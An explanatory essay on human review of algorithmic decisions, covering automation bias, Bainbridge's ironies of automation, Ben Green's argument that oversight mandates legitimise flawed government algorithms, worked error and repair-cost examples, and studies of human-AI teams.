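# Human override of flawed algorithms: automation fallacies, and why review can keep a weak system in use

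## Automation fallacies before the age of algorithms

Human override of algorithms means that a person checks an automated system's recommendations and rejects those that look wrong. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes a nurse on a night shift who receives her third alert that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient seems stable when she examines them, and she has to decide whether to act on the alert or dismiss it. Many laws and agencies now allow an algorithm of doubtful quality on condition that a person reviews its output in this way. Critics of the condition, above all the researcher Ben Green, argue that it makes a weak system look acceptable and removes the pressure to repair or withdraw it. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what a person can do when checking a machine, which engineers and psychologists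 have argued about since the early 1950s.

A human-in-the-loop mandate is a rule that permits an algorithm only if a person reviews its outputs or makes the final decision. *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), cites a count of more than forty government policies that require some kind of human oversight or involvement. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the output in a single case, while the system keeps running for the next one. A false override is an override of a correct output. The nurse runs some risk of making one, because after weeks of false alarms she has begun to dismiss alerts by reflex.

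The same article describes a novice who delays reporting a patient's slow decline because the system had flagged nothing. This is automation bias, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. It includes errors of commission (following bad advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because no alert appeared). *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases.

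Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without examining them, perhaps because the caseload leaves no time. It differs from automation bias, which can affect even a conscientious reviewer. Both are hard to distinguish from honest agreement in the records, since all three leave the same approved output. British administrative law has an older, similar problem. It forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion by following departmental policy without considering the individual case. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, Zerilli et al. compare uncritical reliance on an algorithm to fettered discretion.

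### Fitts's list and Jordan's objection

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control. He and his nine co-authors wanted to decide, in general, which jobs in such a system should go to people and which to machines, and they drew up eleven statements. The engineers de Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce them all in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. The list below shortens them slightly.

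| People appeared better at | Machines of the day appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
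| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list is a procedure for assigning each task to whichever does it better, human or machine. Its nickname, MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"), dates from 1970.

Fitts's group was more cautious than many who later used the list. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do in future, and they knew that cost, training and the upkeep of skills would matter too. Their warning has held up better than some of the entries. Few people would now put the long-term storage of information in the human column, and Crootof and colleagues count it among the strengths of algorithms. Judgement is still considered a human strength, and legislators rely on that entry when they require a human reviewer.

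In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan granted that the facts in every existing version of the Fitts list were correct, but he and many later critics rejected the comparison itself. They argued that scoring people and machines on one scale describes a person as another kind of machine, and treats the two as separable when the important thing is how they complement each other. Jordan had some reason to be impatient, since two colleagues, Swain and Wohl, had recently complained that ten years of research since Fitts had produced no adequate systematic method for dividing work between people and machines. Half a century later, Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, still saw little progress.

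De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains why designers have automated what they have. They think it captures the most important regularity, that designers give a task to a machine once the machine does it better. Many of the finer-grained models proposed since then work only for narrow applications or only in the laboratory. This seems a fair defence of the list as a description of past decisions. But the list does little to predict how a person will perform once a machine has taken over the other half of the job, and de Winter and Dodou do not present it as a guide for engineering decisions.

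### Error, substitution and leftovers

Fitts also wrote of "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, see such remarks as early examples of treating the person as an unreliable component, a habit that has lasted in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Anyone who accepts that view will expect errors to disappear when a machine replaces the person. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, call it a "common fallacy" that automation improves performance by eliminating human variability and error.

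Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which lost its GPS signal. The navigation system switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. For more than 24 hours, the crew followed an electronic chart that showed the ship on its intended course while it drifted many miles away. Boats in the area, lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water all pointed to the error, but the crew heeded none of these signs and the ship ran aground.

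Lee and Seppelt point to the design of the display, which hid the quality of its own data from the people responsible for noticing a fault. They also consider a technical malfunction as an explanation for the accident, and one could instead blame careless sailors. A single accident cannot establish how often this happens, and Lee and Seppelt also credit automation with real gains: cargo ships and tankers that needed 30 to 40 crew four decades earlier could sail with 8 to 12. *Reflections on Human Error*, a 1989 paper on aircraft cockpits and similar systems, argues that automation changes the person's role and the types and severity of errors, and may lead to fewer but more critical errors. The slides for *ACME*, a 2002 USENIX computing talk, add that automation turns some operator errors into design errors, which are harder to detect and fix.

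Hollnagel and Dekker question whether engineers should remove human variability even if they could. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams who received new patient monitors for heart operations. Before each procedure, the technicians had to relabel the channels, reassign them and call up a particular window, because otherwise the team could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. In this case, the monitor worked because people used it differently from how its designers had imagined.

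A second mistake is the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. De Winter and Dodou trace the term to Sarter and colleagues in 1997. Dekker and Woods (2002) criticize MABA-MABA lists for relying on this belief. They argue that dividing tasks by quantity fails because automation has qualitative effects, requiring people to adapt their skills and routines. Instead of asking which tasks should go to people and which to machines, they would ask, "How do we make them get along together?"

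Lee and Seppelt describe how operators moved from the plant floor to control rooms when paper mills automated, and lost the vibrations, sounds and smells by which many of them had judged the process. They also report that new radar let ships' crews track more vessels at once, which required more skill in interpreting the rules of the road. Yet 75% of the items on the US Coast Guard's radar examination assessed skills that the equipment had made unnecessary.

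The belief persists in newer trades. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, read over 120 articles by designers of websites and apps, and 62 Reddit posts with their 1,575 comments. They found wide confidence that generative AI would take over the routine work and free people for the creative part. One dissenter said that having to verify the output cancelled out the time saved. These are opinions, and nobody timed the work, but the others had left out the new task of checking the output, which somebody has to do.

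The third mistake, more a practice than a belief, is that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest. The easy parts of a job are usually the easiest to automate, so the rest tends to be difficult, and people now do it with less practice and less sense of the context. Lee and Seppelt describe flight computers that reduce pilots' work during the quiet stretches of a flight but add programming work just before landing, when pilots are busiest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had earlier built the field's best-known argument on the consequences of this practice.

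### Bainbridge's impossible task

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process industries, with examples from the flight deck. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. She started with designers who think human operators are unreliable and inefficient and would like to remove them from the system. Because the designers cannot automate everything, operators keep an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support for doing them. The two most important are monitoring whether the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

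She first discusses what operators need when they take over from the automation. They need manual skill, which decays without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. They also need knowledge of the process, which people acquire by controlling it and retrieve easily only if they use it often. Finally, they need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but someone who has to step in suddenly acts on minimal information. Something has probably gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than average despite now having less.

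Bainbridge argues that an operator cannot be relied on even to watch the system and call for help. Laboratory studies of vigilance showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, which leaves open who will notice when the alarm fails. Plant managers had tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

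The irony Bainbridge calls more serious is that the company installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well. This would be a problem even if the operator were never tired or bored. If a designer can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster, takes more dimensions into account and applies more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions look acceptable. But the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not adequate here, so it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's judgement when the two disagree. Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

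That conclusion depends on two conditions. The first is that the reviewer must work quickly, as her operator must to keep pace with a running plant. An official with a case file and a free afternoon is not under that pressure. The second is that the computer's decisions are fully specified, with nothing relevant left out. A nurse who has just examined the patient may have information the software lacks, and she can use it to disagree without having to out-calculate the software. Only a reviewer limited to the machine's data faces the impossible task in its pure form. How far a given reviewer escapes it depends on that reviewer's information, time and training, none of which is specified by a mandate that merely requires "human review".

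Bainbridge proposed remedies, though they were expensive or slowed the work. Operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Where a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. She also reported a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

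In a retrospective on the paper, Strauch credits her with predicting problems that later led to incidents and accidents. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) extends her argument to current AI by arguing that a model given a narrow task may omit a hazard outside it, and that the person who trusts the model is then the least equipped to notice.

### What people mean by "automation fallacy"

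The phrase "automation fallacy" has no standard definition and no established single origin. It refers to several related errors about what automating a task achieves. Lee and Seppelt's "common fallacy" is the belief that automation removes human error. Business writers usually mean something else. Cutter's *Smart Automation Fallacy* (2019) applies the word to the belief that all human activities can be automated, and Forrester's *The AI Automation Fallacy* applies it to companies that undermine their own future by pursuing automation blindly. David Woods, Dekker's co-author, described to Communications of the ACM the related mistake of thinking "a little more technology will solve the problem".

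Similar terms can also refer to different subjects. In *Automation Is a Myth*, Munn argues that total automation is a fiction and that technical change in work has been piecemeal, a claim about labour history. Economists' "lump of labour fallacy", the idea that there is a fixed amount of work, concerns employment. The fallacies relevant to override are the three older ones (that automation eliminates error, that the rest of the job stays the same, and that people can handle whatever is left) and a fourth that lawyers have described more recently.

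### The MABA-MABA trap

The people who made the earlier mistakes wanted less human involvement. Legislators who distrust algorithms want more, but Crootof and colleagues argue that they make a version of the same error. In what they call the MABA-MABA trap, policymakers worry about what an algorithm cannot do and respond by adding a person to the decision. The reasoning follows Fitts's two columns. Algorithms are fast and consistent but brittle, and they handle norms badly, while people are flexible, understand context and can give reasons. On this reasoning, a person and an algorithm working together should have both sets of strengths.

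Crootof and colleagues accept some truth in the columns, but note that the person also brings human weaknesses, such as inconsistency, prejudice and fatigue, and that the combination produces failures of its own, including automation bias and the gradual loss of skills. A hybrid can then be "the worst of both worlds", in which human slowness delays the algorithm, human bias makes it less consistent, and the algorithm's speed leaves the reviewer no time for an informed decision.

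Solove and Matsumi (2024) describe a similar trap in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They distinguish an "Awful Human Argument", that people decide badly and machines can do better, from a "Better Together Argument", that machines can augment and improve human decisions. They find both far too optimistic for decisions about human beings. An agency that relies on both arguments buys the algorithm because its officials decide badly, then counts on the same officials to correct it, which is the irony Bainbridge identified in control rooms.

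The trap is not a case against human review as such. Crootof and colleagues say they disagree among themselves about the merits of human and algorithmic decisions, and they mention chess, where teams of a person and a computer for some time beat either playing alone. They complain that legislators seldom specify the person's role. A reviewer may be there to correct errors, give reasons, protect the dignity of the person affected, carry responsibility or slow the process down, and these jobs need different powers and training. Crootof and colleagues want the law to regulate person and machine as one system, including the interface and the surrounding organisation, as regulators of railways and nuclear reactors have learned to do.

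In 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down after staff took actions that uncovered its core. Their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the core, so the accident was not simply human error. Unlike the crew of the *Royal Majesty*, the staff could not check their instruments by looking outside.

A later case bears more directly on what happens to a flawed system after its operators fail to prevent an accident. In 2017 the US destroyer *John McCain* collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control to one another without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised it was the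 wrong one. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then set aside almost $500 million to fit its destroyers with an altered version of the same system over the following decade. It decided to replace the touchscreen controls with physical throttles and wheels only in 2019, in response to surveys of the fleet.

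## The argument that override keeps weak algorithms in use

After the collision of the *John McCain*, the US Navy charged the captain and then bought an altered version of the same navigation system. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies encourage something similar. In his view, people cannot do the checking these policies expect, but the policies still make flawed algorithms look acceptable (legitimisation). Legitimisation becomes entrenchment when it leads an agency to keep using a flawed algorithm without repairing it.

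Legitimisation does not always lead to entrenchment. A court may accept a system because a person reviews it, while the agency keeps improving it. An agency may also leave a bad algorithm alone only because it has no money to fix it. Green offers much more evidence of legitimisation than of entrenchment, and most of the doubts about his argument concern whether the first leads to the second.

### Forty-one policies, two flaws

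Green gathered 41 documents by searching for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, reading academic and news coverage, and looking up the paperwork on some disputed American risk-assessment tools. Crootof and colleagues cite these as more than forty policies, but the collection is broader than that word suggests. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten are manuals, court rulings and similar papers about the American tools. He did not draw a random sample, so the proportions below may not hold for the world's rules in general.

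| Approach to oversight | Documents | What it requires | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | Some human involvement, or safeguards where there is none | A token reviewer is enough to comply |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | A person who may depart from the output | People tend to use this power badly |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A reviewer who can disagree, understands the algorithm and weighs other information | Nobody defines "meaningful", and its parts are hard to achieve or do little good |

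The first approach hardly affects the systems that people protest about. In criminal courts and child-welfare offices, a person usually makes the final decision already, so restricting wholly automated decisions changes nothing there. Where the restriction does apply, an agency can comply by adding someone who approves everything. Twelve of these laws also let people ask for human review after an automated decision, but many of those affected will not know they can ask, and the decision may have harmed them before any review.

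Ten of the fourteen documents in the second group concern the disputed American tools, whose developers and users present the override as a safeguard. The company behind COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, acknowledges that the tool makes mistakes and encourages staff to override it where appropriate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly relied on judges' discretion when it let them consult COMPAS at sentencing.

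The first flaw Green identifies is that little evidence supports any of the three approaches. He cites experiments and field studies in which people followed bad outputs and rejected good ones, though he also mentions a child-welfare agency whose staff overrode many of its algorithm's errors. The second flaw he identifies follows from the first, because if reviewers cannot reliably correct the algorithm, their presence reduces scrutiny of it without reducing the harm.

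Green derives a rule from this by asking why an official would want frequent overrides. One reason is that nobody trusts the algorithm to be accurate or fair. In that case, he says, the agency should improve the algorithm, and stop using it if the improvements are not enough. The other reason is that the algorithm leaves out something essential to the decision. The agency should then add the missing factor, or stop using the algorithm if that is not feasible.

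The first half of the rule seems right to me as a default for any agency, but the second half is too strict if taken literally. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that calculates the risk of a medical treatment assuming blood transfusions are available. If a patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, the doctor can quickly adjust the estimate. It would make little sense to withdraw the system because of such cases, or to program in every belief a patient might hold.

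### Three ways review could protect a weak system

Green's second flaw contains two mechanisms, and a European regulator has since described a third.

The first is false security. Officials approve a system they would otherwise have refused, because they believe a reviewer will catch its errors. Green's example is the Austrian employment service, which uses an algorithm to inform decisions about what help job seekers receive. The service praises the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when critics point to the algorithm's limitations, the service calls the output a mere "second opinion" that a person has to review. Both descriptions could be true, since a precise tool may still need checking, but Green objects that the service can use whichever suits the occasion.

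The second mechanism moves blame to the reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As Crootof and colleagues explain Elish's term, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system, and regulators found that Boeing had misled them about it, so the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information.

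A reviewer can deserve blame. Crootof and colleagues think it is legitimate to hold people responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Green accepts that operators should not be completely immune from blame, and says that the Detroit police who wrongly arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match could have investigated more thoroughly. But he objects that the police chief, who had chosen the system, and the vendors, who had supplied it, blamed only the investigation.

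Having a human operator does not always protect a system from being shut down. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Arizona's governor still shut down the test programme.

The third mechanism is less testing before release. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations may give thorough testing a low priority because they assume human checks will deal with any defects. The EDPS warns that this reliance on people can discourage validation (testing whether a system works as intended) and delay improvements.

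The EDPS's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. The providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the software. The case is a good example of false security, but it is weaker evidence that human review reduces testing, because the EDPS does not show that IBM would have tested more if no doctor had reviewed the recommendations.

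### How review can add errors

Reviewers can correct many errors and still make the decisions worse overall. In a hypothetical example, an algorithm decides 10,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of these errors, which leaves 600. They also wrongly override 5% of the 9,000 correct outputs, which adds 450. The total is 1,050 errors, 50 more than the algorithm would have made alone.

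To find the break-even point, let *e* be the algorithm's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override. Review removes *ec* errors per case and adds (1 − *e*)*f*. It therefore reduces the total only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*, which is the same as *c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

With an error rate of 10%, the right-hand side is 9. Reviewers must therefore be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one, but the reviewers in the example are only eight times as likely. If they cut their false overrides from 5% to 4%, total errors would fall to 960 and review would help. Equivalently, more than half of all overrides must be right. At the 5% rate, 400 out of 850 are right, or about 47%.

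This counts every error equally, which an agency may not want to do. If it thinks wrongly refusing a benefit is twice as bad as wrongly paying one, it can reasonably accept more false overrides in the claimant's favour.

The threshold rises as the algorithm improves. At an error rate of 5%, reviewers would have to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. At 20%, they would have to be more than four times as likely, and the same reviewers would cut 2,000 errors to 1,600. Review therefore helps most when the algorithm is bad. An agency with a poor system can truthfully report that its reviewers improve it, even though 16% of the people it deals with still get the wrong decision.

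Some official guidance gives reviewers a reason to override even good algorithms. Green cites British and European regulators who warn that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Suppose an algorithm errs in 100 of 10,000 cases, and reviewers override 500 outputs to show they are paying attention. Even if they correct all 100 errors, they introduce 400 new ones.

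The rate of agreement alone is weak evidence of how well people review an algorithm's recommendations. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether the officers examined those cases carefully, or whether they were right to depart from the recommendations in the other 5%.

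### Why an agency might leave the fault alone

Override keeps a weak algorithm in use only under a further assumption about what the agency gains from a repair. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a repair costs $300,000 and prevents 500 of the algorithm's errors, each of which would cost the agency $1,000 in appeals, refunds and lost reputation. The repair saves $500,000, so the agency makes it.

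If people review the outputs and the agency believes that they catch 40% of the errors, it expects only 300 of the 500 to cause trouble. The repair then seems worth $300,000, which is what it costs. If the agency also expects the reviewers to bear 30% of the blame, and its own cost falls in proportion, the repair is worth only $210,000 to it, so it leaves the algorithm as it is.

In general, the agency makes the repair only if

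*nk*(1 − *b*)(1 − *s*) > *R*,

where *n* is the number of errors the repair would prevent, *k* is the cost of each, *b* is the share the agency believes reviewers catch, *s* is the share of blame it expects them to bear, and *R* is the price of the repair. False security raises *b*, and blame-shifting raises *s*. On these figures blame-shifting alone would not stop the repair, which would still be worth $350,000. Less testing works through *n*, because an agency cannot count errors it has not found. If it knew of only 250, the repair would seem worth $250,000 at most, even without any reviewers.

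This can happen even if the agency is right about its reviewers. The table combines the two examples and shows how many errors remain in 10,000 cases when reviewers correct 40% of wrong outputs and wrongly override 5% of correct ones.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Repaired algorithm | 500 | 775 |
| Errors the repair prevents | 500 | 275 |

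With review in place, the repair prevents only 275 errors, because the reviewers would have caught some of the 500 anyway and they wrongly override some of the outputs the repair corrects. At $1,000 an error, that saves $275,000, which is less than the repair costs. The repair is therefore not worth buying, even though the agency knows its reviewers' record exactly and has shifted no blame. The agency would do best to repair the algorithm and drop the review, but a human-in-the-loop mandate rules that out.

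The effect reverses if overrides lead to repairs. Without reviewers, an agency may never learn which outputs are wrong. If it logs the overrides and checks who was right, it can find the fault more cheaply. If this lowers the cost of the repair to $180,000, even the agency that values it at $210,000 will go ahead. The agency may also learn from the log that reviewers catch only 10% of the errors, not 40%. The repair is then worth $315,000 to the agency, which is enough to justify the original price.

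Where people review a sample of decisions, the EDPS recommends using the findings to update the system and train its operators. Someone also has to check the outputs that reviewers accepted, because a log of overrides omits the errors they missed.

### What Green infers

Green does not measure any of these quantities. His evidence for the second flaw is mainly what courts, agencies and vendors have said to defend their systems. Their statements show that people point to the reviewer when someone criticises the algorithm, but not that they would have repaired or withdrawn it without a reviewer.

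A direct test would count repairs to algorithms at similar agencies with and without a mandate for human review, or at the same agency before and after one. This would be difficult, partly because, as Green notes, people in many of the settings he discusses already made the final decisions before anyone required them to. The mandate did not change who decided, so it could affect repairs only through what officials and the public believed about the reviewers.

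Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman that offers some indirect support. The more AI was involved in a legal decision, the less legitimate people thought the decision was. Crootof and colleagues point out that adding a person might then make a decision seem more legitimate, whether or not that person gives accurate reasons. In the same study, however, the source of the data mattered far more than who or what made the decision.

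Green also argues that even perfect reviewers could not justify using an algorithm that violates human rights or expands surveillance, and that by removing its errors they would make it harder for critics to object. He may be right, but he assumes that the use is unjust. Someone who thinks the police should be allowed to use accurate facial recognition will see the reviewer's corrections as a benefit.

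### What else a reviewer is for

A reviewer may also serve a purpose that error counts don't measure. Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes that a human in the loop might serve, some more admirable than others.

| Purpose | Example |
|---|---|
| Correction | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate for a patient who refuses transfusions |
| Resilience | A pilot takes over when the autopilot fails |
| Justification | A judge explains the length of a prison sentence |
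| Dignity | A person, and not only a machine, considers someone's case |
| Accountability | A doctor takes legal responsibility for a treatment |
| Standing in | An official's presence shows that "something has been done" about automation |
| Friction | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade |
| Keeping jobs ("warm body") | A driver stays in an automated truck |
| Interface | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialised software |

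A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains decisions needs to understand how the system reached them but doesn't need the power to change them, and one who is there only to take the blame needs no power over the decision.

A legislature might therefore accept the 50 extra errors in the example for the sake of dignity or an explanation. Crootof and colleagues call such a trade "debatably worthwhile", but they suspect that many reviewers serve only as stand-ins, which is close to what Green means by legitimisation. They also warn that professionals who want to protect their jobs may claim that their role is to correct errors. If lawmakers want fewer errors, they could require better algorithms instead of human review, which would also avoid the errors that reviewers add.

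Green partly answers the argument that human review serves other purposes. He agrees that some decisions require human judgement of the individual case, but concludes that a person should make those decisions, with an algorithm involved only if research shows that it helps. He doubts that someone can exercise free judgement after seeing a score, because people give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. This reply works better against those who value discretion than against those who want an explanation or someone to hold responsible.

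### Woods and the fear of machines

In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods (not Dekker's co-author David Woods) objects from the opposite side, arguing that people are biased against machines and regularly prefer a worse human to a better algorithm. He counts the demand for a human in the loop as a form of this bias, because it puts human involvement ahead of results. He cites studies in which patients preferred a human provider even after hearing that the machine was more effective. In a 2018 survey of more than 2,000 patients, only 36% would have agreed to robot-assisted surgery.

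If Woods is right, weak algorithms are less likely to stay in use than Green fears. One of his examples is an experimental hiring algorithm at Amazon that, as Reuters reported in 2018, kept recommending men over women for engineering jobs. Amazon continued to use human screeners instead. Woods regards this as a loss, since none of the coverage showed that the algorithm was worse than the people it would have replaced. He also suggests that Amazon dropped the algorithm for fear of criticism instead of improving it. But according to Reuters, Amazon had edited the program to remove the bias it found, and had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, before the story became public. Amazon thus tried to repair the algorithm before withdrawing it, which is the order Green's rule requires. The case is only weak evidence of what an agency would do if it could point to a reviewer as a safeguard.

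Woods's evidence varies in quality. He cites Tesla's claim that cars using its semi-autonomous features have one accident every 3.34 million miles, and compares it with a national figure of one crash every 492,000 miles. But Tesla supplied its own figure, and the comparison does not account for differences in roads or the age of the cars. A person also supervises a semi-autonomous car, so the figure does not measure how well the car would drive on its own.

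He also found, in a survey, that judges assigned more responsibility to autonomous vehicles than to human-operated cars for the same conduct, and awarded more damages. This seems to conflict with the idea of a moral crumple zone, and with the report by Crootof and colleagues that American judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots. Both findings can be true if judges are hard on machines when there is nobody else to blame. A company that expects this has a reason to keep a person in the loop, even if that person can do little.

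Woods concedes that people sometimes trust machines too much, and that a badly designed algorithm can do more damage than one bad official because it decides so many cases. Green accepts that algorithms often predict better than people and that reviewers reject good advice. Woods's argument can be used to defend legitimisation. If people distrust a good algorithm without reason, a reviewer who reassures them may help it into use. But the same reassurance works for a bad algorithm, and a mandate that requires only a person's presence gives no way to tell the two cases apart.

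Woods and Green disagree mainly about what to do when there is little evidence. Woods would compare the algorithm with the people now doing the job and use whichever performs better. Green, who does not answer Woods by name, puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the algorithm.

### Institutional oversight and its costs

Green thinks review can probably be improved somewhat. For example, agencies could ask reviewers for a preliminary decision before showing them the algorithm's output, or require written reasons for an override. But training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and Bainbridge's problem remains, since the agency usually adopted the algorithm because it predicts better than its staff. Green also finds the purpose of these policies contradictory, because they are meant to provide both the consistency of fixed rules and the flexibility of human discretion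 but don't specify which should prevail when the two conflict.

He would replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. It applies to high-stakes decisions and has two stages, both of which come before the agency may use the algorithm.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report to justify the algorithm. The agency must rule out uses that would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was. Green includes police facial recognition among these. The agency then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, applying a higher standard when the stakes are higher. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if tests have shown that it is accurate and fair for the task, and if outsiders can examine its code, training data and development.

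| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, mainly or entirely; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mainly or entirely | People decide, mainly or entirely; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

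An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together must also show that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, because these are quick and cheap to run, and then with the officials who will use the system. The agency should also plan to monitor the system once it is in use, including whether overrides differ by race. Green found no existing policy that required testing people and the algorithm together before use.

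In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether to approve it. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a version of the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

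This would partly address all three mechanisms. An agency could no longer assume that review works, its leaders would have signed the justification, and testing would have to come first. It would also shift the argument after an accident from whether the operator was careless to whether the agency should have adopted the system.

Green doesn't estimate the resources this testing would take. Experiments with working officials take them away from their cases, and a small town may have nobody who can design one. Testing also delays any benefit from the algorithm. Suppose an agency handles 10,000 cases a year, and its officials get 1,500 wrong without an algorithm. Even the poor combination in the earlier example would get only 1,050 wrong, so each year of testing would mean 450 more wrong decisions. Green points out that an agency can reform its work in other ways while it waits, but it may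 not do so.

The approval might also create a new false sense of security. A council that has approved an algorithm has some reason to defend it, and councillors may understand the tests no better than a busy reviewer understands the output. Green admits that getting the public to take part effectively remains an open problem. A fixed expiry date for the approval would help, because the agency would then have to show how the system had performed in practice.

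### Four questions for each case

Whether override helps keep a weak algorithm in use or exposes its flaws depends on facts that vary by agency. Four questions help identify the relevant facts.

1. **What was wrong with the algorithm?** An agency can fix an inaccurate prediction or add a missing fact, but neither repair helps if the use itself is unjust.
2. **What could the reviewer do?** This includes the time and information available, and what happened to staff who disagreed.
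3. **What did review catch?** The answer has to include false overrides, or the 400 corrections in the example would look like a success.
4. **What led to repair or withdrawal?** If it was a record of overrides, review did the opposite of what Green fears. If it was a lawsuit or a newspaper, review may have done nothing, or may have delayed the repair.

The captain of the *John McCain* had already switched to manual mode because of the system's errors, but the Navy decided to replace the touchscreens only after surveying its sailors.

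## Studies of people who can override an algorithm

Green's argument depends on two claims that experimenters can test separately. The first is that reviewers correct too few errors to be relied on, and the second is that the power to override makes people accept an algorithm they would otherwise refuse. Researchers have gathered a great deal of evidence on the first claim, some of it more favorable to reviewers than Green's account, but much less on the second.

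### People and algorithms, together and apart

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and could therefore override the algorithm.

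Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g* to compare such different tasks. It is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average). A *g* of 0.5 means that one group's average was better by half a standard deviation, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
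|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people did better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

These results suggest that an agency whose staff decide alone would, on average, make better decisions by giving them an algorithm. But if the algorithm is already better than the staff, the agency would do better still by letting it decide without human review. Andrew Keane Woods could cite the first result in favour of algorithms, and Green could cite the second against relying on reviewers.

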